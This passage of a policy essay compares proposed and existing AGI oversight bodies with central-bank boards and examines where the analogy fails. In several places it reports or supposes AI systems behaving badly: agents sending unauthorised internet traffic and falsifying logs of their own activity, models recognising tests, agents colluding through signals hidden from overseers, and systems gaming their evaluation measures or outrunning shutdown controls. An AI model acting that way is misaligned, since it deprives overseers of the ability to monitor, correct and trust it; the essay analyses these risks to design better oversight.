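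Katz and Miran also proposed their plan because they thought the Supreme Court might soon end the governors' protection, and they wanted a substitute in place. The Court's 2026 ruling in *Cook* has made a substitute less urgent. Their complaint about the 2020 strategy is harder to reject, and Tucker partly agrees with it. He thinks the Fed should have consulted the public on its inflation target instead of discussing it privately with members of Congress. Congress could require such consultation without making anyone easier to dismiss.

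### Three kinds of decision in an AGI project

An AGI project would have to decide whether a model is safe to train or deploy, who gets access and on what terms, and what the system is used for. In a private project, unelected executives would make these decisions. As Van 't Klooster argues about bankers, keeping a decision in private hands does not make it more democratic.

The table applies the conditions that separate the three decisions most clearly.

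| Condition | Is the model safe? | Who gets access? | What is it used for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Partly: legislators can set a risk limit, but nobody can measure the risk well | Only once legislators have written the rules | Only for specific bans |
| Settled preferences | Mostly: people fear a catastrophe but disagree about acceptable risk | No | No, apart from a few abuses |
| Commitment problem | Yes: releasing early is tempting | Yes: a government could cut off its critics | Yes: a government could use the system to stay in power |
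| No big choices about wealth, values or power | Usually met | Not met | Not met |

A legislature could delegate decisions about the safety of AGI models if it first chose how much risk to accept. An AGI board would then judge whether each model stayed within that limit. Tucker suggests the same division for banks, with politicians approving how resilient the financial system should be and officials making the banks meet that standard.

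A system that could do most people's jobs would shift wealth and power even if it were safe. The legislature should therefore vote on the first release of such a system, but only if the board has first approved it as safe.

Board members may earn little esteem for caution, because the public rarely thanks anyone for a disaster that did not happen and AI researchers tend to admire people who build powerful systems. Some members could come from fields such as aviation safety, where colleagues respect a person who grounds a faulty aircraft.

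Suppose the project has enough computing power for 10 million users, but 100 million people want to use its system. The project could sell access to the highest bidders, reserve it for hospitals and schools, or hold a lottery. Each method would benefit different people, so elected legislators should choose among them.

An independent tribunal could then apply their rules, for instance by deciding whether a clinic counts as a hospital. Tucker accepts the need to judge individual cases fairly as a reason to insulate officials from politics, but not as a reason to let them write the rules too. The tribunal would also make it harder for a government to cut off a hostile newspaper or an opposition party.

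Whether to use an AGI system for war, policing or medical research is a choice about values, so elected politicians should make it, but not the head of government alone. Rulers have historically needed an assembly's consent to raise taxes. Tucker would keep the power to create money away from presidents and prime ministers because it would let them raise funds without that consent. A leader with AGI might need fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and so have less reason to seek anyone's consent. The legislature could authorise each major use by law, much as it approves a budget.

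A few bans are suitable for delegation. Nearly everyone would agree that no government should use the system to rig an election or spy on judges, and these rules are fairly easy to state. An independent board with full access to the system's records could enforce them.

### Where the three decisions overlap

A safety decision can easily determine who gets access to a model. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. The board might reasonably decide that a general release is too dangerous and allow only 50 security companies to use it. Those companies would gain a large advantage over their competitors, although the board only meant to prevent cyberattacks.

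Whether a model is safe also depends on its use. A model that is safe for translating documents may be unsafe for controlling weapons, so a board that approves models for stated uses can veto a military policy. A government that wants a model to control weapons will in turn press the board to call it safe.

Legislators may welcome this confusion. Any rule on access would anger someone, and if they avoid writing one for that reason, the board will have to ration access through its safety conditions and legislators can blame the board for the result. The minister in Tucker's example similarly leaves economic policy to the central bank.

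Tucker's rules for agencies with several tasks offer a partial remedy. Each task would have its own committee, and most members would sit on only one, so most of the people judging safety would have no say in access. The safety committee would also have to name the danger each restriction is meant to prevent and show that a milder restriction would not be enough.

Restrictions that favour some users over others need a further check. The board could impose one for 90 days, but extending it would require the legislature's approval. If legislators failed to act, the 50 companies that still had access would lose it too. This would not make the public less safe, and it would give the companies a strong reason to demand a vote.

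## Boards proposed or in place for AGI developers

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government-run AGI project also separates safety decisions from strategic ones. Congress would create a civilian board that could approve or refuse large training runs and the use of new models inside the project. The board would judge only whether each step is technically safe, and other officials would decide matters such as whether to negotiate with a foreign rival after a pause. AI companies have so far set up weaker bodies, mostly voluntarily.

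### An expert board for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes her appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants. The President nominates up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The Department of Energy may reject that board's recommendations, but her board would make binding decisions, like the commission that licenses American nuclear power plants.

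The project could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board accepted its safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the supermajority. If a board of five needed four votes, any two members could block a training run, and no single party could approve one. The project would also need a supermajority to resume training after a pause. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test.

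Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by contacting a duty officer, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A halt of more than an hour would need approval from senior staff, and the board would have the final say on whether to extend it. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse the staff's power to halt runs, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

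Qualified members would be hard to find. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a strong publication record would not be enough. She suggests recruiting from independent safety organisations such as METR and from military testing. But few organisations do this work, and a member from METR might have to judge evidence from former colleagues.

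The largest gap in her proposal is the lack of a term length or a rule on removal. A president could therefore replace the whole board after it refused a training run, and courts might strike down even a clause limiting removal. She concedes that safety and strategy overlap, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts.

### Safety teams inside a company

A board needs to know what the project's systems can do to make good decisions. Caputo examined how this worked at OpenAI in October 2024. One team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the company's leaders and the board. The group could also recommend doing nothing if it thought a risk was not real. The chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, and the membership changed every year. The board was supposed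 to check the chief executive, but it relied on people he had chosen for information about risks.

Caputo wants safety staff to have job protection, a reserved fund, and appointments approved by the board. This would make it safer for them to report bad news. But they would still only give advice, and their protection would last only as long as the board could defend it. Caputo thinks companies would also need outside regulation.

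### Shareholders or an industry regulator

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. Each company's charter would strengthen its board, for example with more frequent meetings and more resources for internal oversight. The company's home government could ban unsafe products or stop development, but would promise not to seize the company.

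Bostrom prefers a shareholder-owned company to a new public institution because property law is well established and rich and powerful shareholders would have a reason to defend it. The company could also place data centres in several countries. In one version, the data centres would keep running only while enough foreign governments sent them coded approval messages, so a government that seized the company might gain little.

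He also argues that his model is fairer than a US government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. He puts inequality in world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and in control of a US-only project at 0.96, on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything).

Votes could be more concentrated than wealth. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If 1 per cent of all shares were special, their holders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

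Bostrom's safeguards mainly protect the company's owners from governments, and do much less to prevent the owners from interfering in its safety decisions. He relies on the government for safety rules but expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI advances very quickly. One of his remedies is an oversight board that continuously monitors the company. The board would need protection from both the company and the government.

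*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a private regulator for AI modelled on FINRA, the private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. Thomas prefers a private regulator because, after *Slaughter*, the President can control any agency that Congress might choose, but cannot dismiss a private regulator's board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the regulator.

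A government agency would have to approve the body's rules, so politicians would still have influence. The design also suits an industry with several competitors better than one with a dominant project. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because they want their rivals inspected. He would also require new independent members to win support from a majority of the industry members. If there were only one major developer, it could fill all the industry seats and veto every independent candidate.

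### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a trust that insulates part of its board from investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. This power grew in stages and covered four of the seven board seats when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

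The trust has only limited control of the fourth seat. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The company's founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on it. If the committee withheld its consent and left the seat empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders.

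Those shareholders include the seven founders, who jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each founder has one vote on how to use that block. Each also has about 240 million ordinary shares, including some options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Public investors cannot outvote either the founders or the trust.

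The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. They also cannot veto a model's release. Their power resembles a president's power to appoint Fed governors more than a governor's vote on interest rates.

The trustees' job security matters as much as the directors'. In Anthropic's original 2023 design, trustees served for one year and chose their successors. This kept investors from picking them, but the one-year term gave a dissenting trustee little protection from the others. The design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

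Anthropic's directors must balance investors' profits, the interests of people the company affects and its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These goals are unranked, so directors could defend either a cautious or a fast release. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is expensive.

On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Keeping this promise could soon be very expensive, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, or 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The trust gives the promise some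 support, but three of its directors cannot enforce it alone.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI kept a non-profit in control when it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety and security committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so they are harder to abandon than a company policy.

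On paper, this committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's trust. But its members come from the Foundation's board, and at the time of the restructuring everyone on that board, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The Foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, which it can use to fund good causes, so a halt that hurt the company would leave the Foundation with less to spend. Anthropic's trust doesn't have this conflict, because its special share pays nothing.

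### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints its main terms. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the results.

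The committee must receive reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The clause that creates it does not mention terms of office, protection from removal or power to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also provides no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. The companies will meet to develop shared standards, and according to the text, it may later make sense to turn the promises into law.

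No such law had followed by late November. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Anthropic has a safety and risk committee on its board. Its two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

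Amodei has also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with permanent access equal to an employee's, and Altman has agreed to do the same at OpenAI, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Apollo's first placement at OpenAI lasts only four months, so an evaluator who wants another has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The paper's main objection is that evaluators can warn a company but cannot stop it.

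OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a government evaluator should be able to block a release. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory government test before each release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the tester could not block the release, and that the company could go ahead if the test missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed the test.

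### How the bodies compare

The table compares each body with the Fed's Board of Governors. "Yes" means the body has roughly the same feature, "partly" means it has a weaker version, and a dash means its design sets no clear rule. In the last column, "yes" means an elected legislature or government can openly override the body.

| Body | Who appoints | Term | Removal rule | Mandate | Funding | Binding power | Reporting duty | Who can override |
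|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's Board | President and Senate | 14 years, staggered | For cause | Set by law | Own income | Bank rules, and 7 of 12 votes on interest rates | Testimony, votes, minutes | Congress, by law |
| Expert board for a government project | Yes: President and Senate | — | — | Yes: technical safety | — | Yes: can refuse training and internal use | — | Yes: Congress, by law |
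| Protected safety teams | Partly: leaders, with the board's approval | — | Yes: protected from dismissal | Partly: company policy | Yes: reserved fund | No: advice only | Partly: to leaders and the board | No: company leaders |
| Company with worldwide shareholders | No: shareholders | — | — | Partly: optional public benefit | No: investors and sales | Yes: runs the company | Partly: company reports | Yes: host government |
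| Private industry regulator | Partly: its own board, with an agency veto | Partly: over four years, staggered | Yes: only the board can remove | Yes: set by law | Yes: levy on computing | Partly: an agency approves its rules | Partly: to the agency | Yes: the agency, within legal limits |
| Anthropic's board | Partly: the trust fills most seats | Partly: three years, staggered, once most founders leave | No: the trust can remove its directors | Partly: mission and profit | No: investors and sales | Yes: runs the company | Partly: company reports | Partly: government, under general laws |
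| OpenAI's safety committee | No: the Foundation's board | — | — | Partly: safety and security | Partly: the Foundation, which owns company shares | Yes: can halt a release | — | Partly: government, under general laws |
| Accord committee | No: the company | — | — | Partly: check controls and get problems fixed | — | Partly: no stated power to halt | — | No: the company |
| Embedded evaluators | No: the company | No: four months for Apollo | — | Partly: agreed with the company | — | No: can only warn | Partly: company can remove secrets | No: the company |

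The columns for terms and removal have the most gaps. Designers have put more effort into defining what a board may decide than what happens to its members after an unpopular decision. OpenAI's committee, for example, has a clear power to halt a release, but a Foundation board that disliked the halt could presumably change the committee's membership. Adding a fixed term and a definition of cause for removal would hardly constrain a company until it wanted to remove a member.

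The existing bodies also depend on the companies they oversee. No outsider appoints OpenAI's committee or the evaluators, and only Anthropic's trustees separate the choice of directors from ownership of the company. None of these bodies has to publish its votes or its reasons for approving a model, so a legislator could not tell whether its members disagreed.

Governments can already override a company's decision to release a model, but not through an orderly procedure. Thomas recounts that the US Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations. An official could use such a power to stop a dangerous system or to punish a company for refusing a government request. Congress, by contrast, has to pass a law to override the Fed, which at least makes it act in public.

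### What would have changed the outcome at OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023. It chose its own members, and no investor could remove them. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The directors would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, so within five days they agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

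Longer terms or a rule restricting removal would not have helped the directors, because nobody dismissed them. A reserved supply of computing power would have weakened Microsoft's position but would not have kept the staff.

A duty to give reasons might have made the staff somewhat less united. The directors gave employees no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour, so his supporters had little to answer. But many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

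Power that comes from public law is the feature most likely to have changed the outcome. Bankers who dislike a Fed rule cannot escape it by moving to another American bank, because the rule applies there too. OpenAI's board had authority over only one company. A law requiring an independent board's approval for every large training run in the country would not have settled who should run OpenAI. Altman and his staff could still have moved to Microsoft, but their next model would have needed the same approval.

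Anthropic's trust would face a similar problem if it tried to replace the company's leaders. The founders could leave and take many researchers with them, and investors would have good reason to fund their new company. Staff might find it harder to leave a dominant AGI project because they could not easily rebuild its systems elsewhere. But they could still refuse to work, and the board would need enough loyal engineers to keep the systems secure during the dispute.

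## Where the analogy with central banks fails

Even with long terms, protection from removal and the force of law, an AGI board would govern something very different from an interest rate. Designers can allow for some of the differences, but two are much harder to address. The project might grow strong enough to ignore the legislature, and its systems might become too capable for anyone to judge.

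### Breadth

A central bank influences the whole economy with a few financial tools. It can make borrowing more expensive, buy bonds or lend to a bank in trouble, but it cannot pick a military target, design a drug or read people's messages. An AGI project might do all three and also replace much of the workforce.

Seven economists can cover most of what an interest-rate committee decides, but a board of seven would struggle to cover the subjects an AGI project raises, which include biological weapons, hacking, employment and elections. The reward for capturing the board would also be larger. Nixon wanted the Fed to produce a boom before one election, while a president who controlled a dominant AGI project might never have to risk losing an election again. Protections that have mostly held at the Fed could fail when a president has that much to gain.

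The best reply is to give the board less to decide. Hastings-Woodhouse limits her board to technical safety, and Tucker's test for delegation also favors a narrow task. But a narrow task is hard to keep narrow. Rost, writing about an AI system with a limited role in government, describes three ways its role could grow. Legislators who like the results may vote to hand over more tasks. In a crisis, the system may exceed its powers, and politicians may approve this afterwards because it worked. And some problems do not fit neatly inside any boundary.

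Central banks have grown in similar ways. In 2020, for example, the Fed set up a programme to lend to American states and cities. Rost suggests a different remedy for each kind of growth: limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. An AGI project's charter could include all three.

### Reversibility

If the FOMC sets interest rates too high, it can cut them at its next meeting, though some people will have lost jobs or homes by then. A board that wrongly allows a project to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot get them back once other people have copied them. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with cars, which a manufacturer must be able to trace and recall.

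An escaped system could be even harder to recover. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, points out that AI agents often run across many cloud services and countries, so there may be no single physical off-switch. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) observes that a central bank can flood the banks with money when other safeguards fail, but that nobody has an equivalent tool for a harmful AI system that is already spreading.

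A safeguard against irreversible harm therefore has to work before the harm occurs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a trading desk. Monitoring cannot undo an oversized trade, so the firm blocks any order above a fixed size before it reaches the exchange. This example holds even though the paper's simulation adds little support. Extra monitors did not reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the simulation, but it fixed the timing of the catastrophe independently of the monitoring, whereas real monitors sometimes notice a warning sign in time.

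A project can also keep many of its decisions reversible. If customers can use a model only through the project's own servers, the project can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did when the US government made it disable Fable 5.

A board's power to switch off a system becomes less effective as people come to depend on that system. If hospitals and power companies had used it for five years, people could die if it were switched off. Delay can also do permanent harm, since some patients would die waiting for a drug that the system could have found. A board therefore cannot assume that refusal is always the safe choice.

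### Outside feedback

Thousands of people outside the Fed check its decisions. Investors who hold ordinary government bonds lose money if inflation rises, so bond prices can move within minutes of a decision that looks too lax. Academic economists can put public data into their own models and compare the Fed with the ECB.

Public criticism does not guarantee that a central bank will correct a mistake. In February 2021 the economist Lawrence Summers warned that government spending could set off high inflation, but the Fed did not raise rates for another year. Most bond investors missed the danger too. Still, the warning was public, so Congress could later ask why the Fed had not acted on it.

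An AGI project with no close rival would have few informed critics, because its test results would be secret, most of the specialists would work for it, and nobody could compare it with a similar project. Mehta notes that no market continually reprices the risk an AI company creates, and that auditors cannot check AI capability against a balance sheet. A share price is a poor substitute for such a market because shareholders profit from a risky release and bear only a small part of any damage it causes, whereas bondholders suffer directly from inflation, the harm a central bank is supposed to prevent.

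A government could deliberately create critics of an AGI project. The United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 to compete with the one at Los Alamos, and the two now review each other's work. An AGI project could give a second team, under separate management, the same secret evidence and the job of finding mistakes. The second team would probably catch technical errors, but it would be less likely to question whether the project should exist, because both teams' careers would depend on it.

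### Speed

The FOMC has eight scheduled meetings in 2026 and can call extra ones, as it did twice in March 2020 to cut rates when the pandemic spread. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, compared with several years for the credit cycle that bank regulators watch.

Meeting more often would not solve the problem if members did not know what to discuss. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A board would not have learned about it in June even if it had met every day.

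Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review planned in advance. Suppose a project finishes a model every six weeks and one team needs ten weeks to check each. After a year, the project has built eight models and the team has checked four. By the time the team finishes checking the fourth, that model is 22 weeks old and the project has built three newer ones. More teams would shorten the queue, but each review would still end at least ten weeks after the model was finished.

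A slow board is mainly dangerous if work continues while it deliberates. If each new stage needs the board's approval, the project has to wait, and a project with no close rival loses the least by waiting. In an emergency, staff can halt a training run before the board decides, and under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, news of a credible threat would reach the board within hours.

Her model for urgent warnings is a US system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes an automated check that can refuse or restrict an AI agent's actions at machine speed, but only a person can approve them.

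These measures suit planned steps better than accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet rule out an AI system improving itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. A board could not meet in time to stop that, so its only chance would be to refuse the training run beforehand.

### Override

A legislature can change a central bank's mandate or abolish the bank, although this is much harder for the ECB than for the Fed. The Fed's power depends on the law, so if Congress repealed the Federal Reserve Act, banks would no longer have to follow the Fed's rules. An AI system, by contrast, would work just as well after its charter ended.

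Some critics think that central banks can already escape political control. In *The myth of central bank independence*, Fazi argues that euro area governments depend on the ECB, when it should be the other way round. He accuses the ECB of forcing Silvio Berlusconi from office in Italy in 2011 and of shutting down Greece's banks in 2015. His account is polemical. In Greece, the ECB refused to raise its limit on emergency loans, and the government then closed the banks for three weeks. But Greece could neither create euros nor change the ECB's treaty alone, so it had no practical way to override the decision. The EU's governments could have overridden it together, but governments might be unable to control a dominant AGI project even by acting together.

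Suppose a legislature charters an AGI project to speed up medical research and protect the country's computer networks. Five years later the project runs the defences of hospitals, banks and the army, and earns more from customers than from the state. Legislators become worried and change its mandate. It must shut down its most capable system within 30 days and use only weaker ones until outsiders can check them. The directors think this is a terrible mistake.

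| What has to happen | At the Fed | At the AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators learn that a change is needed | They read public figures on prices and jobs | They rely on secret evidence, much of it from the project |
| Staff carry out the new law | They change an interest rate or stop buying bonds | They shut down a system that other services depend on |
| Someone confirms that they did | Anyone can check market rates and the Fed's accounts | Inspectors have to find every running copy |
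| Legislators respond to a refusal | They can replace its leaders or take away its legal powers | They face a project with its own income and control of vital networks |

If legislators voted to shut the project down within 30 days, the directors could resist without openly refusing. They could say that closing so quickly would expose hospitals to cyberattacks and ask for six months. Legislators could not easily tell whether this was true. If they cut the project's budget, it could fund itself from sales. If they sent the police, the officers would need to know which machines to turn off, and might rely on the project to protect their communications. The project would then carry on as before despite the new law.

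Rost warns of this gap between legal authority and the practical ability to use it, as do Rosenbacke and colleagues. The remedy is to make the project stop unless the legislature acts, so that legislators do not need the project's cooperation. The Second Bank of the United States, an early American central bank, is a partial precedent. In 1833 President Andrew Jackson stopped depositing government money in it. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending across the country, partly to force Congress to renew its charter. Businesses suffered, but Congress let the federal charter expire in 1836.

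An AGI project could need renewal much more often. Bostrom's idea of data centres that run only while they receive coded approval messages could work here too. In the scenario, the legislature's inspectors would send a new code every 30 days and would stop sending codes if the project missed its deadline. The directors could no longer defy the law by carrying on as usual, because they would have to persuade engineers to bypass the code requirement.

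The locks would also need regular tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The legislature could order part of the project to shut down once a year, which would also show which hospitals had no backup. But it would have to install the locks while the project was still too weak to refuse them, and a sufficiently capable system might find a way around them. This difference weakens the analogy more than any other that comes from the project's strength rather than its intelligence.

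### When overseers can no longer judge

Rost argues that theories of government assume, without saying so, that those who hold power and those who oversee them have roughly comparable minds. He calls this "cognitive comparability". Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the gap is small enough for legislators to judge the results, so the other checks still work when one is weak.

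Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with legal authority over a limited task. Its overseers might have every file and still be unable to follow its reasoning, so transparency would be of little use to them. They could not judge its answers to their questions or know when it deserved a penalty, and it might be able to avoid one. Transparency, answerability and sanction would fail together because all three depend on the overseers being able to evaluate the system.

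One reply is that overseers can judge a system's results without understanding its reasoning, as patients do with surgeons. Rost considers this the most promising route but sees two obstacles. The system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also learn to influence the measures people use to judge it, and overseers would need to understand its reasoning to notice this.

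The argument is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks must fail beyond that point. He answers a similar charge of circularity by showing that his criteria give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely pass the accountability test. This is a fair defence of the criteria, but it does not show whether or when a real project will reach a radical gap.

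His evidence from current AI governance is also limited. In a companion paper, Rost rates six arrangements, from software that predicts reoffending to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Accountability is already strained for the simple reoffending software, mainly because its developer keeps the method secret, a problem that a disclosure law could fix. Disclosure helps less with advanced models that can recognise when they are being tested. But the most capable models in his sample also have the weakest rules, so Rost concedes he cannot separate the effects of capability and weak rules on accountability. He made all the ratings himself. He says strong accountability for a highly capable system would count against his theory.

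An AGI board also differs from Rost's example because its members are human, so legislators can question them and understand their motives. The gap in ability is between the members and the project's systems, so Rost's argument applies only partly while the members can still test a model and refuse it. If they start approving whatever the project's own AI recommends because they cannot assess the alternatives, the legislature will be in the position Rost describes.

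*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) offers a reason for more optimism. American courts already review agencies that know far more than judges do. They check whether an agency considered the evidence, followed the required process and gave its real reasons. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court did not need to know how to design an airbag to reject an agency's decision to drop a car safety rule. It rejected the decision because the agency had not explained why it ignored the option of requiring airbags.

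This approach should work fairly well for a human board but is less reliable for an AI system, which may give convincing reasons that did not drive its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents falsified logs of their own activity in July 2026. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than people can learn about an official's. Until then, overseers need records that the system cannot alter.

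### Could AI tools help overseers keep up?

Overseers could use AI to search records, repeat tests and look for hidden faults. Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. For example, a computer can verify every line of a formal proof, even if no person could have discovered it. But nobody has a similar method for verifying that an AI system will behave well next year.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at one specific gap in ability, weaker AI would successfully oversee stronger AI about 52 per cent of the time in debates but only 10 per cent when looking for sabotage hidden in code. The estimated success rates fall as the gap grows. Adding people does not reliably help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which people and AI together answered questions better than either did alone, but notes that other researchers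 found the benefit depended heavily on the task.

The overseers' AI might also cooperate with the system it is supposed to watch. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research in which AI agents colluded through signals hidden from their overseer, and suggests using a different model for oversight to reduce this risk. But if one project is far ahead of everyone else, the overseers would have to choose between a weaker model from outside and a stronger one built by the project itself.

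The legislature could improve this choice by giving the auditor its own computing power and one of the project's older models that outsiders had studied for a long time. AI tools would help overseers keep up only if the project sometimes had to wait for them, so the board could refuse to let the project move so far ahead of the older model that the auditor could no longer detect faults planted as a test.

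### Compared with one person in control

Defenders of the analogy can reasonably set a lower standard than matching the Fed. An AGI board only has to work better than a chief executive or a president in sole control.

Most of these differences from central banks favour a board over a single leader. One person would know even less about the project's many effects and would have no better way to recall an escaped system. Subordinates who feared for their jobs would be less likely to criticise that person honestly. A single leader could decide alone to defy the legislature, whereas a board of seven with several appointers would need four members to agree. The gap between human and machine ability would be just as wide for one person as for seven.

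One person can act faster, but this is mostly useful for stopping something, which a board can leave to a duty officer.

Voters can remove a president but not an insulated board, which gives presidential control one clear advantage. Critics such as Justice Thomas would give this great weight. But it protects the public only while elections remain fair, and a president with sole control of AGI would have unusual power to make them unfair.

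A board could also make the project look safer than it is. Mehta considers a similar objection to his own proposal, that copying the ratios and categories of bank regulation could give false assurance if the conditions that make them work are missing. He replies that he treats his measures as tools to test and correct, not as finished measurements. An AGI board could likewise publish the results of its shutdown drills and the planted faults its auditor missed.

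That reply does not fully answer the objection, because comparing a board with a president assumes that the project will go ahead either way. A respected board could persuade legislators to allow a project they would otherwise have refused. That could leave the public in more danger, even if the board governed the project better than a president would.
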